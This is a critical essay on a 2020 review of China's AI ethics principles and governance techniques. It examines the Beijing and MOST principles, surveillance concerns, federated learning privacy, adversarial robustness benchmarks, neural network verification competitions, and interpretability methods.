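# Wu, Huang and Gong's 2020 review of China's AI ethics principles and governance technology

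## The review and the principles it surveyed

*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020) is a review article in the journal *Engineering*. It covers the ethical standards that Chinese government bodies, research institutes and companies have set for artificial intelligence (AI), and the technical methods researchers are developing to implement them. Its authors are Wenjun Wu of Beihang University's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, Tiejun Huang of Peking University's School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science, and Ke Gong of an institute for AI development strategy at Nankai University in Tianjin. The journal received the manuscript on 19 September 2019, accepted it after revision on 25 December, and published it in the March 2020 issue.

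By 2020, dozens of organisations around the world had published ethical principles for AI. These are general statements of how people should build or use AI, and they have no legal force of their own. The review covers both such principles and governance technology, its term for techniques that put the principles into effect in AI systems or check whether a system complies with them. Most of the systems it is concerned with are deep neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple computing units whose settings come from training on data. No programmer writes the rules such a model follows, so even its developers can struggle to explain why it gave a particular answer.

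According to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of one of the main documents the review covers, Huang was one of the seven members of the expert committee that wrote the document for China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). The review does not mention this. Huang's role makes the review an account from inside China's policy community, although a committee seat is hardly a financial conflict of interest and there is no sign that it distorted the survey.

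### The argument

Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) start from harms. A Tesla on autopilot in China failed to identify a road-sweeping truck, with fatal results. Critics complain that software for parole decisions is biased by ethnicity and cultural background. A lending algorithm might turn down applicants on similar grounds. (The authors date the Tesla crash to 2015, as they do in the Chinese edition, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* (2020). The crash that fits their description, in Hebei province, happened in January 2016.)

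Wu, Huang and Gong argue from these cases that statements of AI ethics from many countries have converged on a few common principles, which researchers, practitioners and regulators widely accept. They reason that stating principles does not enforce them, so engineers need techniques to constrain or test real systems. Chinese researchers are developing such techniques alongside their foreign peers, but most of the techniques are immature.

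The techniques include federated learning (training one shared model across several data holders without pooling their raw data), tests with deliberately altered inputs, mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, tools for explaining and tracing decisions, and measures of fairness. Wu and colleagues describe the Chinese work on them as "mostly in their preliminary stages". They want Chinese companies to do more to turn new explanation methods into open-source tools, as IBM, Facebook and Microsoft had done. They write that the main international conference on fairness in AI is not well known among Chinese AI researchers, and that China's computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists mostly work on AI ethics separately. They therefore recommend international and cross-disciplinary agreement on principles, more joint research, open engineering platforms with ethics tools built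 in, well-defined moral test cases, and ethics education for everyone who develops, manages or uses AI.

The claim of convergence gets much less scrutiny than the techniques, although everything else rests on it. Its accuracy depends on what the Chinese documents contain.

### The Chinese documents

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national strategy called the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, the plan called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessment by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030. It also called for codes of conduct for the people who design AI products. Wu and colleagues cite the plan for the idea that AI has both technical and social attributes, which the state must manage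 carefully if AI is to be reliable. The plan had real influence inside government because it gave ministries work to do, but it created no ethical duty that a court could enforce against a company.

The Beijing AI Principles followed in May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, published them with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) dates the launch to Saturday 25 May, but the printed text of BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) is dated 28 May.

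The 15 principles fall into three groups. Seven concern research and development. Developers should benefit society and the environment, serve humanity and respect people's privacy, dignity and freedom, take concrete steps against foreseeable risks, and keep systems robust and controllable. They should also design for fairness, transparency and traceability, look after people whom AI applications would otherwise neglect, and set up open platforms so that nobody monopolises data.

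Three principles are about the use of AI systems. People who operate these systems should understand them well enough to avoid misuse. Those affected should give informed consent and have a way to withdraw their data or the service when something unexpected happens. They should also receive education and training to help them adapt emotionally and technically.

The remaining five, on governance, are the most distinctive. The drafters advise caution in promoting applications that could have a huge impact on employment. They want international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that change as the technology does, and more specific guidelines for particular fields. They also want continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and of superintelligence, which would exceed them. The passage on cooperation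 mentions a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta, Danit Gal reports that Yi Zeng, one of the drafters, traced the phrase to the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which forms of life evolve together rather than in competition. BAAI and its partners presented the principles as "an initiative" and included no procedure for enforcing them.

Huang's committee at MOST released its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. In New America's translation, the eight headings are harmony and friendliness; fairness and justice; inclusivity and sharing; respect for privacy; security, safety and controllability; shared responsibility; open collaboration; and agile governance. Some of the text under them is specific. On privacy, for example, the committee wanted people to have a right to know and a right to choose, and ways to revoke permission to use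 their data. On safety, it wanted systems that auditors could eventually inspect and trace. MERICS calls the document the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021. But the principles were not binding. The committee wrote that developers, users and others "should" adhere to them, and attached no penalties. Gal describes compliance with AI ethics as a field of soft law, which fits every set of principles here.

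Company commitments were weaker still, because a company can drop them when it likes. Tencent announced in 2018 that AI should be "available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable". MERICS rates Tencent's principles as the most detailed any Chinese company had produced. For Baidu, Wu and colleagues mention only its membership of the Partnership on AI, an international consortium for working out good practice. The Partnership says its members "endeavor to uphold" a set of tenets. It announced Baidu as its first Chinese member on 16 October 2018 (Partnership on AI, 2018). Clark (2020), in *Import AI 202*, reported on 22 June 2020 that Baidu had left, about 20 months after it joined and three months after the review came out.

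Wu and colleagues also omit the Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline, which China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released in draft on 31 May 2019. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) led the drafting. This omission matters most because the pledge came closer to enforcement than any of the principles the review lists. Under its Article 10, companies would carry out ethical reviews and the industry would gradually build mechanisms to supervise itself. Seven years later, MIIT and nine other departments issued trial rules requiring ethics reviews for AI activities that pose ethical risks (the 2026 Ethics Review Measures). Wu and colleagues also leave out the principles of Megvii, a facial-recognition company.

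### From 27 texts to five principles

Wu and colleagues organise their survey around principles from *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), not from any of these documents. That paper compared 27 sets of AI principles from universities and non-profits, governments, and companies.

Zeng and colleagues compared the texts by checking them for keywords. They chose ten topics by hand: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence. They gave each topic a few keywords, such as "bias" and "discrimination" for fairness. Because drafters use different words for the same idea, they then expanded the lists with word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that tend to appear around it. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point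 in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by this score, read down the ranking until they reached one whose meaning clearly differed from the keyword's, and kept every word above it. A text covered a topic if any word on the topic's list appeared in it at least once, and its score was the percentage of the ten topics it covered.

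Companies wrote comparatively often about collaboration and comparatively little about privacy and security. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less than academic and non-profit bodies did, though there were only four government texts and two of those came from the same Japanese ministry. Zeng and colleagues note that "race" can refer to an arms race or to a person's ethnicity, and a word count does not distinguish the two. A word count also cannot distinguish a firm commitment from a passing mention.

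Wu and colleagues report that this analysis "identified" the keywords common to the proposals, and they draw five principles from it:

- security and privacy
- safety and reliability
- transparency
- accountability
- fairness

That overstates what the analysis found, because the researchers had picked the ten topics before counting anything. The review's list keeps six of them, with security and privacy on one line, and adds reliability, which was neither a topic nor a keyword. It drops the other four: humanity, collaboration, sharing, and AGI and superintelligence. The Chinese edition narrows the list further by translating "security" with a word for confidentiality.

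The source is also an odd choice for a survey of China. Only one of its 27 texts was Chinese, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, and Zeng himself had led the work on it. The comparison dates from 2018, so it could not include the Beijing AI Principles or the Governance Principles. Contrary to the review's use of their work, Zeng and colleagues concluded that no existing set of principles was complete, and argued for linking them in a broader framework where each could supply what others lacked. They regretted that most of the texts did not address AGI or superintelligence.

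All five principles appear in some form in both Chinese documents of 2019, and MERICS finds that the Governance Principles broadly resemble the European Union's ethics guidelines on privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability. The Chinese and European texts therefore converge on these points, at least in vocabulary, but the Chinese texts also contain a good deal more.

| Theme missing from the five | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
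|---|---|---|
| Employment | Caution about applications with huge effects on jobs; new forms of human-AI work | No separate provision |
| Harmony | "Optimizing Symbiosis" between humans and AI | Human-machine harmony |
| Shared benefits | Open platforms; equal opportunities for regions and industries | Smaller regional gaps, no digital divide, no data monopolies |
| Agile governance | Revise rules as AI develops | Upgrade management methods; look for risks and resolve them |
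| Long-term planning | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |

Wu and colleagues probably selected these principles because their review looks for techniques to implement them. An engineer can devise a test or an algorithm for privacy, robustness or fairness, but no algorithm can decide how quickly a city should replace its taxi drivers. The review returns to international cooperation in its recommendations and cites a survey of AGI safety when discussing how machines might make moral choices, but it doesn't treat either as a principle that needs a technique. That is a reasonable way to limit a short paper, but it means the review's account of progress covers only the part of Chinese AI ethics that already looked like an engineering problem.

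### Principles and practice

Another concern is whether the principles changed what anybody did, which MERICS examined in 2021. It studied the principles and the organisations behind them but did not discuss the review. It found a large gap between broad statements of ethics and the standards, laws and company rules that would put them into practice. Few companies had turned their commitments into procedures. In healthcare, where regulation was furthest along, the existing ethics committees did not oversee most medical AI, because its developers were technology firms and not healthcare companies. MERICS says other countries have such gaps too, but considers China's particularly pronounced.

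But citizens and regulators also challenged some uses of AI. In 2019, a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its use of facial recognition at the entrance, and won. After a face-swapping app caused an outcry over privacy that summer, regulators demanded corrections from its parent company and later required online services to label face-swapped content. MERICS believes that Chinese scholars and officials are genuinely concerned about ethics.

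It found mass surveillance and ethnic profiling alongside that concern. Several video-surveillance projects across China required software that could identify Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the state has detained in large numbers in Xinjiang. Alibaba, a member of the league behind the Beijing AI Principles, had developed facial-recognition software that could identify them. When researchers asked Uniview, a surveillance-camera maker, about its software for tracking Uighurs, the company pointed to its ethics code and ethics panel.

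Wu and colleagues don't mention any of this. They discuss bias in government uses of AI, as in the parole example. But they mention facial recognition as a technology that attackers might fool, never as one that the police might use against a minority.

Megvii is the best test of the principles because it was close to the people who wrote them. Its executive Yin Qi sat on the MOST committee with Huang, and the company was a founding member of BAAI. It had published its own principles and, unusually, had set up an AI Ethics Committee to advise the board based on internal investigations and whistleblower reports. One of the committee's listed international members said he had never joined. MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

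On 9 October 2019 the US Department of Commerce added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the list. WorldECR (2019), a trade publication on export controls, reports that Megvii was among those added and that the grounds included surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The legal news service JD Supra also cites involvement in human rights violations as the reason. Megvii objected to the listing. Wu and colleagues submitted their revised manuscript nearly six weeks after the organisations were listed.

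The listing does not prove what Megvii's products did in Xinjiang. It was an administrative decision by a government in a trade dispute with China, and no court had tested the evidence. MERICS relied on other material, from the press and from researchers who study the surveillance industry, but it only places Megvii among the firms "associated with" software for tracking minorities. For judging the principles, Megvii's guilt or innocence matters less than the fact that a foreign government had made a grave accusation against a company whose executive helped write China's most official statement of AI ethics, and nobody was responsible under that statement for investigating it. The statement calls for an accountability mechanism under the heading of shared responsibility, but the committee did not create one.

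MERICS argues that China's leaders see no contradiction between ethics principles and ethnic profiling, though the combination looks hypocritical to outsiders. They rank national security and social stability as the highest collective goods, above personal privacy, transparency, accountability and individual rights. The Communist Party claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. If it regards part of the population as a terrorist threat, it can use AI against those people and still sincerely try to protect the majority from harmful AI. The same logic explains why China's data rules restrict what companies may collect but leave the state almost free to use citizens' data for policing. The first article of the Governance Principles rests on "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". MERICS accordingly takes the first phrase to mean stability as the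 party defines it, and the second not to imply liberal democratic values.

A critical European institute drew this interpretation from official texts and conduct; no Chinese leader has put it in those terms. It fits the evidence better than simple insincerity would, since it accounts for both the real effort on consumer privacy and the cameras. If it is right, the review's claim of worldwide agreement is weaker than it looks, because two governments can both endorse "fairness" or "privacy" and disagree about whether the police are bound by it.

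Governance technology cannot settle that disagreement, because engineers test a system against a specification that somebody else has approved. Suppose a police force orders software that recognises members of an ethnic minority. Engineers could make the software hard to fool, train it without pooling raw data and keep a full record of its decisions. A fairness measure would show that it treats one group differently, but the police force's specification requires it to do so.

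## Protecting data and testing models

Privacy and safety are easier to specify than fairness. A company can require that customer records never leave its own servers, or that an image classifier give the same answer as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. Wu and colleagues propose federated learning for requirements on data, and adversarial testing and formal verification for requirements on model behavior.

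### Federated learning

To train a model, developers usually copy all the training data into one place. Wu and colleagues write that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and China's Cybersecurity Law, both in force by 2018, make this harder for companies.

Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stays with its holders. In each round, a coordinating server sends the current model to every data holder. Each holder trains it on its own records and sends back the changed settings, or weights. The server averages the weights, counting each holder in proportion to its number of records, and starts the next round with the result.

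Suppose a bank has 800 records, a shop has 200, and the model has a single weight. After local training, the bank's copy has a weight of 0.2 and the shop's has 0.7. The shared weight is (800 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.3. A plain average would be 0.45 and would give each shop record four times the influence of each bank record.

This calculation only makes sense if both are training the same model on the same fields. That is horizontal federated learning, which would suit a bank and a shop that both offer credit and record the same details about different customers. In vertical federated learning, they have the same customers but record different details, such as incomes at the bank and purchases at the shop. Each trains the part of the model that uses its own fields. They don't have two copies of the same model to average, so they have to match their customer lists and exchange intermediate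 results. Federated transfer learning is for cases where both the customers and the fields differ. The aim is to apply what a model has learned from one dataset to the other.

Wu and colleagues write that companies using these three forms are "always able to establish a united model" without gathering their data in one place. The forms do cover every combination in principle, but if the bank's data and the shop's have nothing useful in common, there is nothing to transfer, and the joint model could be worse than two separate ones.

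Privacy is a bigger problem for the claim. The raw records stay where they are, but each holder computes its update from them, and the update can reveal them. Suppose a model multiplies each field by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the holder trains it to reduce the squared error, one step on one customer changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that customer's value for the field, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone. If the error is 0.5, the customer's income is 30 (in thousands) and the customer has missed 4 payments, the changes to the income weight, the missed-payments weight and the constant are in the ratio 15 to 2 to 0.5. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by the third to recover the income and the number of missed payments.

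An update based on many customers mixes their values together, which makes them harder to recover. Deep networks also rarely allow such a simple division. An attacker can instead search for made-up records that would have produced the same update. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that this search can recover training images. It works best when the holder computed the update from only a few records.

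The defences all have drawbacks. In secure aggregation, the data holders mask their contributions with random numbers that cancel out in the total. In the example, the bank's contribution is 160 and the shop's is 140. If they secretly agree on the number 1,000, the bank can send 1,160 and the shop −860, and the server still gets the total it needs, 300. This takes extra messages and a way to recover when a holder drops out mid-round, and the server can no longer inspect individual updates for sabotage. It also doesn't protect two companies from each other, because the shop can subtract its own 140 from the total to find the bank's 160.

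Holders can also limit the influence of each record and add random noise to their updates, a method called differential privacy. This limits what anyone can infer about a single customer, even from the finished model, but the noise makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be worst where there is little data. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Its main drawback is the extra computing time.

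So "always" is true only in the sense that the raw records need not go to a central store. Wu and colleagues go further and call federated learning a technical solution for privacy protection, but they don't discuss leakage from model updates.

Wu, Huang and Gong's claims about Chinese activity are better supported. WeBank, a Chinese online bank, developed an open-source program called FATE (Federated AI Technology Enabler) and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. It also started an effort at the IEEE, an international engineering association, to write a guide to federated learning, which the IEEE published as IEEE 3652.1-2020. An IEEE guide offers suggestions and sets no requirements, so it gives an auditor little to enforce.

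Citing a 2019 survey, Wu and colleagues report that FATE was the only open-source project to support distributed federated learning, in a comparison that included Google's TensorFlow Federated. Later open-source frameworks, such as Flower and NVIDIA FLARE, also train across separate machines. Wu and colleagues also suggest that blockchain contracts could reward companies for taking part. Rewards might attract more participants, but they would not reduce how much the model updates reveal about the underlying data.

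### Adversarial testing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the review's example, hackers alter a picture of a street crossing so that a neural network fails to detect the pedestrians. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration, for instance by letting each colour value change by at most 8 on the standard scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate which way to shift each value to increase the model's error, make a small shift, and repeat.

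Attackers who cannot tamper with the image file can put a printed patch on something the camera sees, such as a light pole or a hat. Researchers at Beihang University, where Wu works, built a generative adversarial network to make such patches look more natural. In this type of system, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. Natural-looking patches are useful for testing because people are less likely to notice and remove them.

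Wu and colleagues say that Chinese researchers' algorithms have shown "excellent performance" in this field. Their main evidence is that a Tsinghua University team took first place in both attack and defence in a contest Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). That is an achievement, but the contest ranked defences only against the attacks that other teams entered that year.

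The review also cites two defences that Tsinghua researchers presented at the 2018 conference. Deep Defense changes the training objective to penalise the model when a small alteration would be enough to change its answer. The other defence, described in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), detects altered inputs with the help of a new training objective called reverse cross-entropy. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class, whereas this objective produces a "reverse" classifier that gives the correct class the lowest probability. The developers found that the network's internal representations then separate normal from altered inputs more clearly. A detector measures how close a new input's representation is to those of normal examples and rejects the input if few are nearby.

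Later in 2019 another Tsinghua-led team tested Deep Defense. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models, using the original developers' code and trained models. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 out of 255:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | After a one-step attack | After a repeated-step attack |
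|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Deep Defense | 79.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

Deep Defense's accuracy also fell to zero under two other attacks that used full knowledge of the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because its developers designed it for alterations measured by the total change to an image rather than the largest change to any one value. They also released it as a simple five-layer network, while the undefended model was much deeper. Adversarial training, which means training on altered images with the correct labels, did best, but the model still got more than four in ten images wrong.

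Reverse cross-entropy was not among the 16 models, even though three of its four developers worked on the benchmark. Its favourable results come from the developers themselves. They reported that images which fooled both the classifier and the detector usually needed changes large enough for people to see, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). That is encouraging, but developers' own tests have a poor record in this field. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes how he and three colleagues broke thirteen more published defences in two months.

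The review presents DEEPSEC, a testing platform built by researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, as a way to evaluate models, attacks and defences. The platform includes more than a dozen attack and defence algorithms. Nicholas Carlini had already called its published results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019).

Carlini mainly objected that DEEPSEC's developers had created altered images using an undefended model and then used them to test defended ones, whereas a real attacker would target the defended model directly. They had also averaged each defence's results over many attacks, although an attacker would pick the one that works best. One standard attack succeeded 30.4% of the time in DEEPSEC but 66% when Carlini rewrote it and ran it on the same model. Some tests allowed every pixel to change by half the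 full brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence in the software and found a significant flaw in each.

In Carlini's GitHub thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the owner of the DEEPSEC repository defended the platform by saying that its paper had explicitly considered only attackers who know the model but are unaware of any defence. The owner added that attacks tailored to a defence depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a given one is the best possible. That is correct, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of defences and doesn't justify testing them with weaker attacks. Carlini answered that the paper should then restrict its conclusions to replayed attacks. He wrote that a conference speaker had already quoted it as evidence that defences work against attackers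 with full access to the model.

That exchange took place in March 2019, six months before the journal received the review, and Wu and colleagues do not mention it. DEEPSEC does not seem to have developed much since. ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* page, using data copied from GitHub in August 2024, lists 15 open issues and dates the last change to 21 May 2019. Dong and colleagues built a separate platform, partly to avoid the same errors.

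The problem persisted in 2024, when Carlini reported in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that changing one line of evaluation code reduced a defence's accuracy to 0%. The defence had just been accepted at the same conference that had published DEEPSEC. Much of the work has since moved to language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers published more than 400 papers on attacking these models between 2023 and 2025 and more than 200 on defending them, and new attacks appear more often than updated defences. Adversarial testing has become a good way to find weaknesses, but passing a test is still weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to break that particular system.

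### Formal verification

Testers can never try every possible alteration. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a model meets a stated property for every input in a given set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every version of one photograph altered within the allowed limit, and the property might be that the label stays the same.

Neural networks are hard to verify mostly because of their activation functions. A common one, ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU unit therefore has two cases, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Wu and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. The running time of every known method therefore grows explosively with the size of the network in the worst case.

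A complete verifier will eventually either prove the property or find an input that violates it, but it may take far too long. An incomplete verifier is much faster. It calculates outer limits on the network's output, and if those limits satisfy the property, the property is proved. If they don't, the property might be false or the limits might be too loose.

For example, if x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, because one of the terms is always zero. A simple incomplete verifier bounds each term separately. Since either term can reach 1, it can only show that the sum is at most 2, so it can't prove that the sum stays below 1.5, although this is true. Checking x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately fixes this, because one term is zero throughout each case and the bound drops to 1. But every such split can double the number of cases to check.

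Bounding each term with a straight line instead of a single number often takes less computation. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1, with no splitting.

The review describes verification frameworks that researchers from East China Normal University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutes developed using linear programming or symbolic propagation. Linear programming finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, so it can bound a network's output once straight lines replace the ReLUs. Symbolic propagation carries formulas from layer to layer, rather than only numerical ranges as a simpler method would, so terms like x and −x can cancel. The review also describes work at ETH Zurich on abstract interpretation, which encloses all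 the values a layer could produce in a geometric shape. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that overly loose shapes lead to "stupid mistakes", but finds that the approach works well in practice.

Wu and colleagues concluded that scalable methods were "neither available nor mature" for modern deep learning, and that existing methods did not extend to different activation functions and network structures. The annual neural network verification competition is the best check on how far this is still true. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

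The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It supports convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks and many activation functions, so the review's criticism about generality is out of date. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

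The 94% figure overstates how well verification scales. Almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable settings) each. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes that list as input. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that one researcher entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the main track.

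The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems used it, and some of those altered a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because their structure is more complicated. One benchmark therefore used two image-classifying transformers cut down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

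Exact answers take a lot of computation, even for networks trained to be provably robust. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran 60,000 checks on six such networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, and 2,994 timed out. For the worst network, 14% timed out. With an alteration limit of 8 out of 255, one network classified 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35% would keep the correct label under every permitted alteration.

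Verifiers are also software, so they can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and they want tools to eventually produce proofs for the properties the tools claim to have verified.

The review's conclusion still holds for large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* finds that exact solvers and abstract interpretation apply only to small networks so far, and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantees. Guarantees are also hard to prove for language because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of a change to a sentence that preserves its meaning, whereas an engineer can define a small change to a photograph by limiting how much each pixel can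 change.

Some researchers are therefore trying other approaches. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for correspondences between transformers and automata, simpler mathematical machines that are easier to analyse. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a guaranteed limit on the probability of a rare unsafe output. Such a limit would be weaker than a proof covering every input, but it could be easier to achieve and would improve on estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* expresses optimism that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. A model with one billion parameters would be about seven times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition and more than 10,000 times the size of the two cut-down image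 transformers.

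## Explaining, tracing and comparing AI decisions

People who are refused a loan usually want to know why, but adversarial tests and proofs of robustness don't give them a reason. To provide one, Wu and colleagues look to interpretation techniques, which show people how a model reaches its outputs. They also include provenance, which records where data, models and outputs came from and how they changed, and fairness measures, which compare decisions between groups or individuals.

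### Simple stand-ins for complex models

The best-known method in the review is local interpretable model-agnostic explanation (LIME), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one prediction at a time without needing access to the model's internals. If a model sorts messages by topic, for example, LIME makes many copies of one message with random words deleted and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word in the formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The explanation consists of these words and their amounts, and the user limits how many words it can contain.

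Explaining a model's predictions can expose problems that accuracy scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

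The formula can also mislead. Suppose a lender's model refuses only applicants who have both missed payments and a short work history, and one applicant has both. If a refusal scores 1, an approval scores 0 and all four possible combinations of the two problems count equally, the best-fitting formula gives each problem a weight of 0.5 and adds a constant of −0.25. The applicant would conclude that each problem caused half of the refusal, when fixing either one would have been enough to get the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail where the model is highly non-linear even close to the prediction, and they suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

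*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes another method for image classifiers, developed by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere. They worked with convolutional neural networks, which scan images with many pattern detectors called filters. They modified each network and trained it so that every filter near the end would respond to one part of an object, such as a bird's head. They then matched the filters to named parts. For each image, they multiplied the strength of each filter's response by how sensitive the network's score was to that filter. The result is the filter's contribution. For example, a head filter might contribute 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%.

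They then merged images with similar contributions into larger and larger groups, which form a tree. The branches near the top describe common ways the network recognises a bird, and each leaf describes a single image. Wu and colleagues call this a LIME method, which is misleading because it uses sensitivities from inside the network, while LIME fits a formula to altered copies of an image.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler one. If the simpler model always matched the complex one, the complex one would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Even when the two models' outputs agree, the explanation can be wrong because the models may use different information. Rudin's example is software that uses age and criminal record, but not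 race, to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simpler model could imitate the software fairly well by using race. A judge would then read the false explanation that the software had predicted an arrest because the person was black.

Zhang and colleagues' own results show a similar gap. On photographs of birds, one network was 96.5% accurate, and the top level of its tree, with about five branches, was 91.5% accurate. But the filter contributions in those branches scored only 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well they matched the contributions calculated from the network. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the method leaves minor filters out of the top branches to keep them readable. The leaves match perfectly, but only because each one copies the full list of contributions for one image, which is not a simple explanation.

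Rudin would rather use models that people can read in the first place. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Her argument is also strong in lending, where the data are mostly columns with obvious meanings, and the review should have considered it. It is weaker for photographs and conversation, where deep networks have a large advantage.

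### Open tools and language models

Wu and colleagues credit Alibaba and Baidu with new interpretation methods but find that Chinese companies lag behind foreign rivals in releasing open tools. Their main comparison is with IBM's AI Explainability 360, which Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. The toolkit offered eight methods for different users. For example, a loan officer could look up similar past applicants, while a rejected applicant could find out which changes would have reversed the decision.

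The toolkit also had two metrics for judging explanations. Faithfulness measures whether the features an explanation ranks as important have the most effect on the model. Monotonicity measures whether the model's performance keeps improving as testers add features from least to most important. By 2021 the toolkit had ten methods and the LF AI & Data Foundation had adopted it, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360*.

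Chinese groups have since released their own tools. Baidu published InterpretDL, an open-source toolkit for models built with its PaddlePaddle software. *Llama Scope* (2024), from a group at Fudan University, covers every layer of Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers seven of the company's models.

The last two are collections of sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents text as lists of thousands of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates such a list by combining a few "features" from a large dictionary. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries contain between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, but only the 50 or 100 most active are used at any point. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it.

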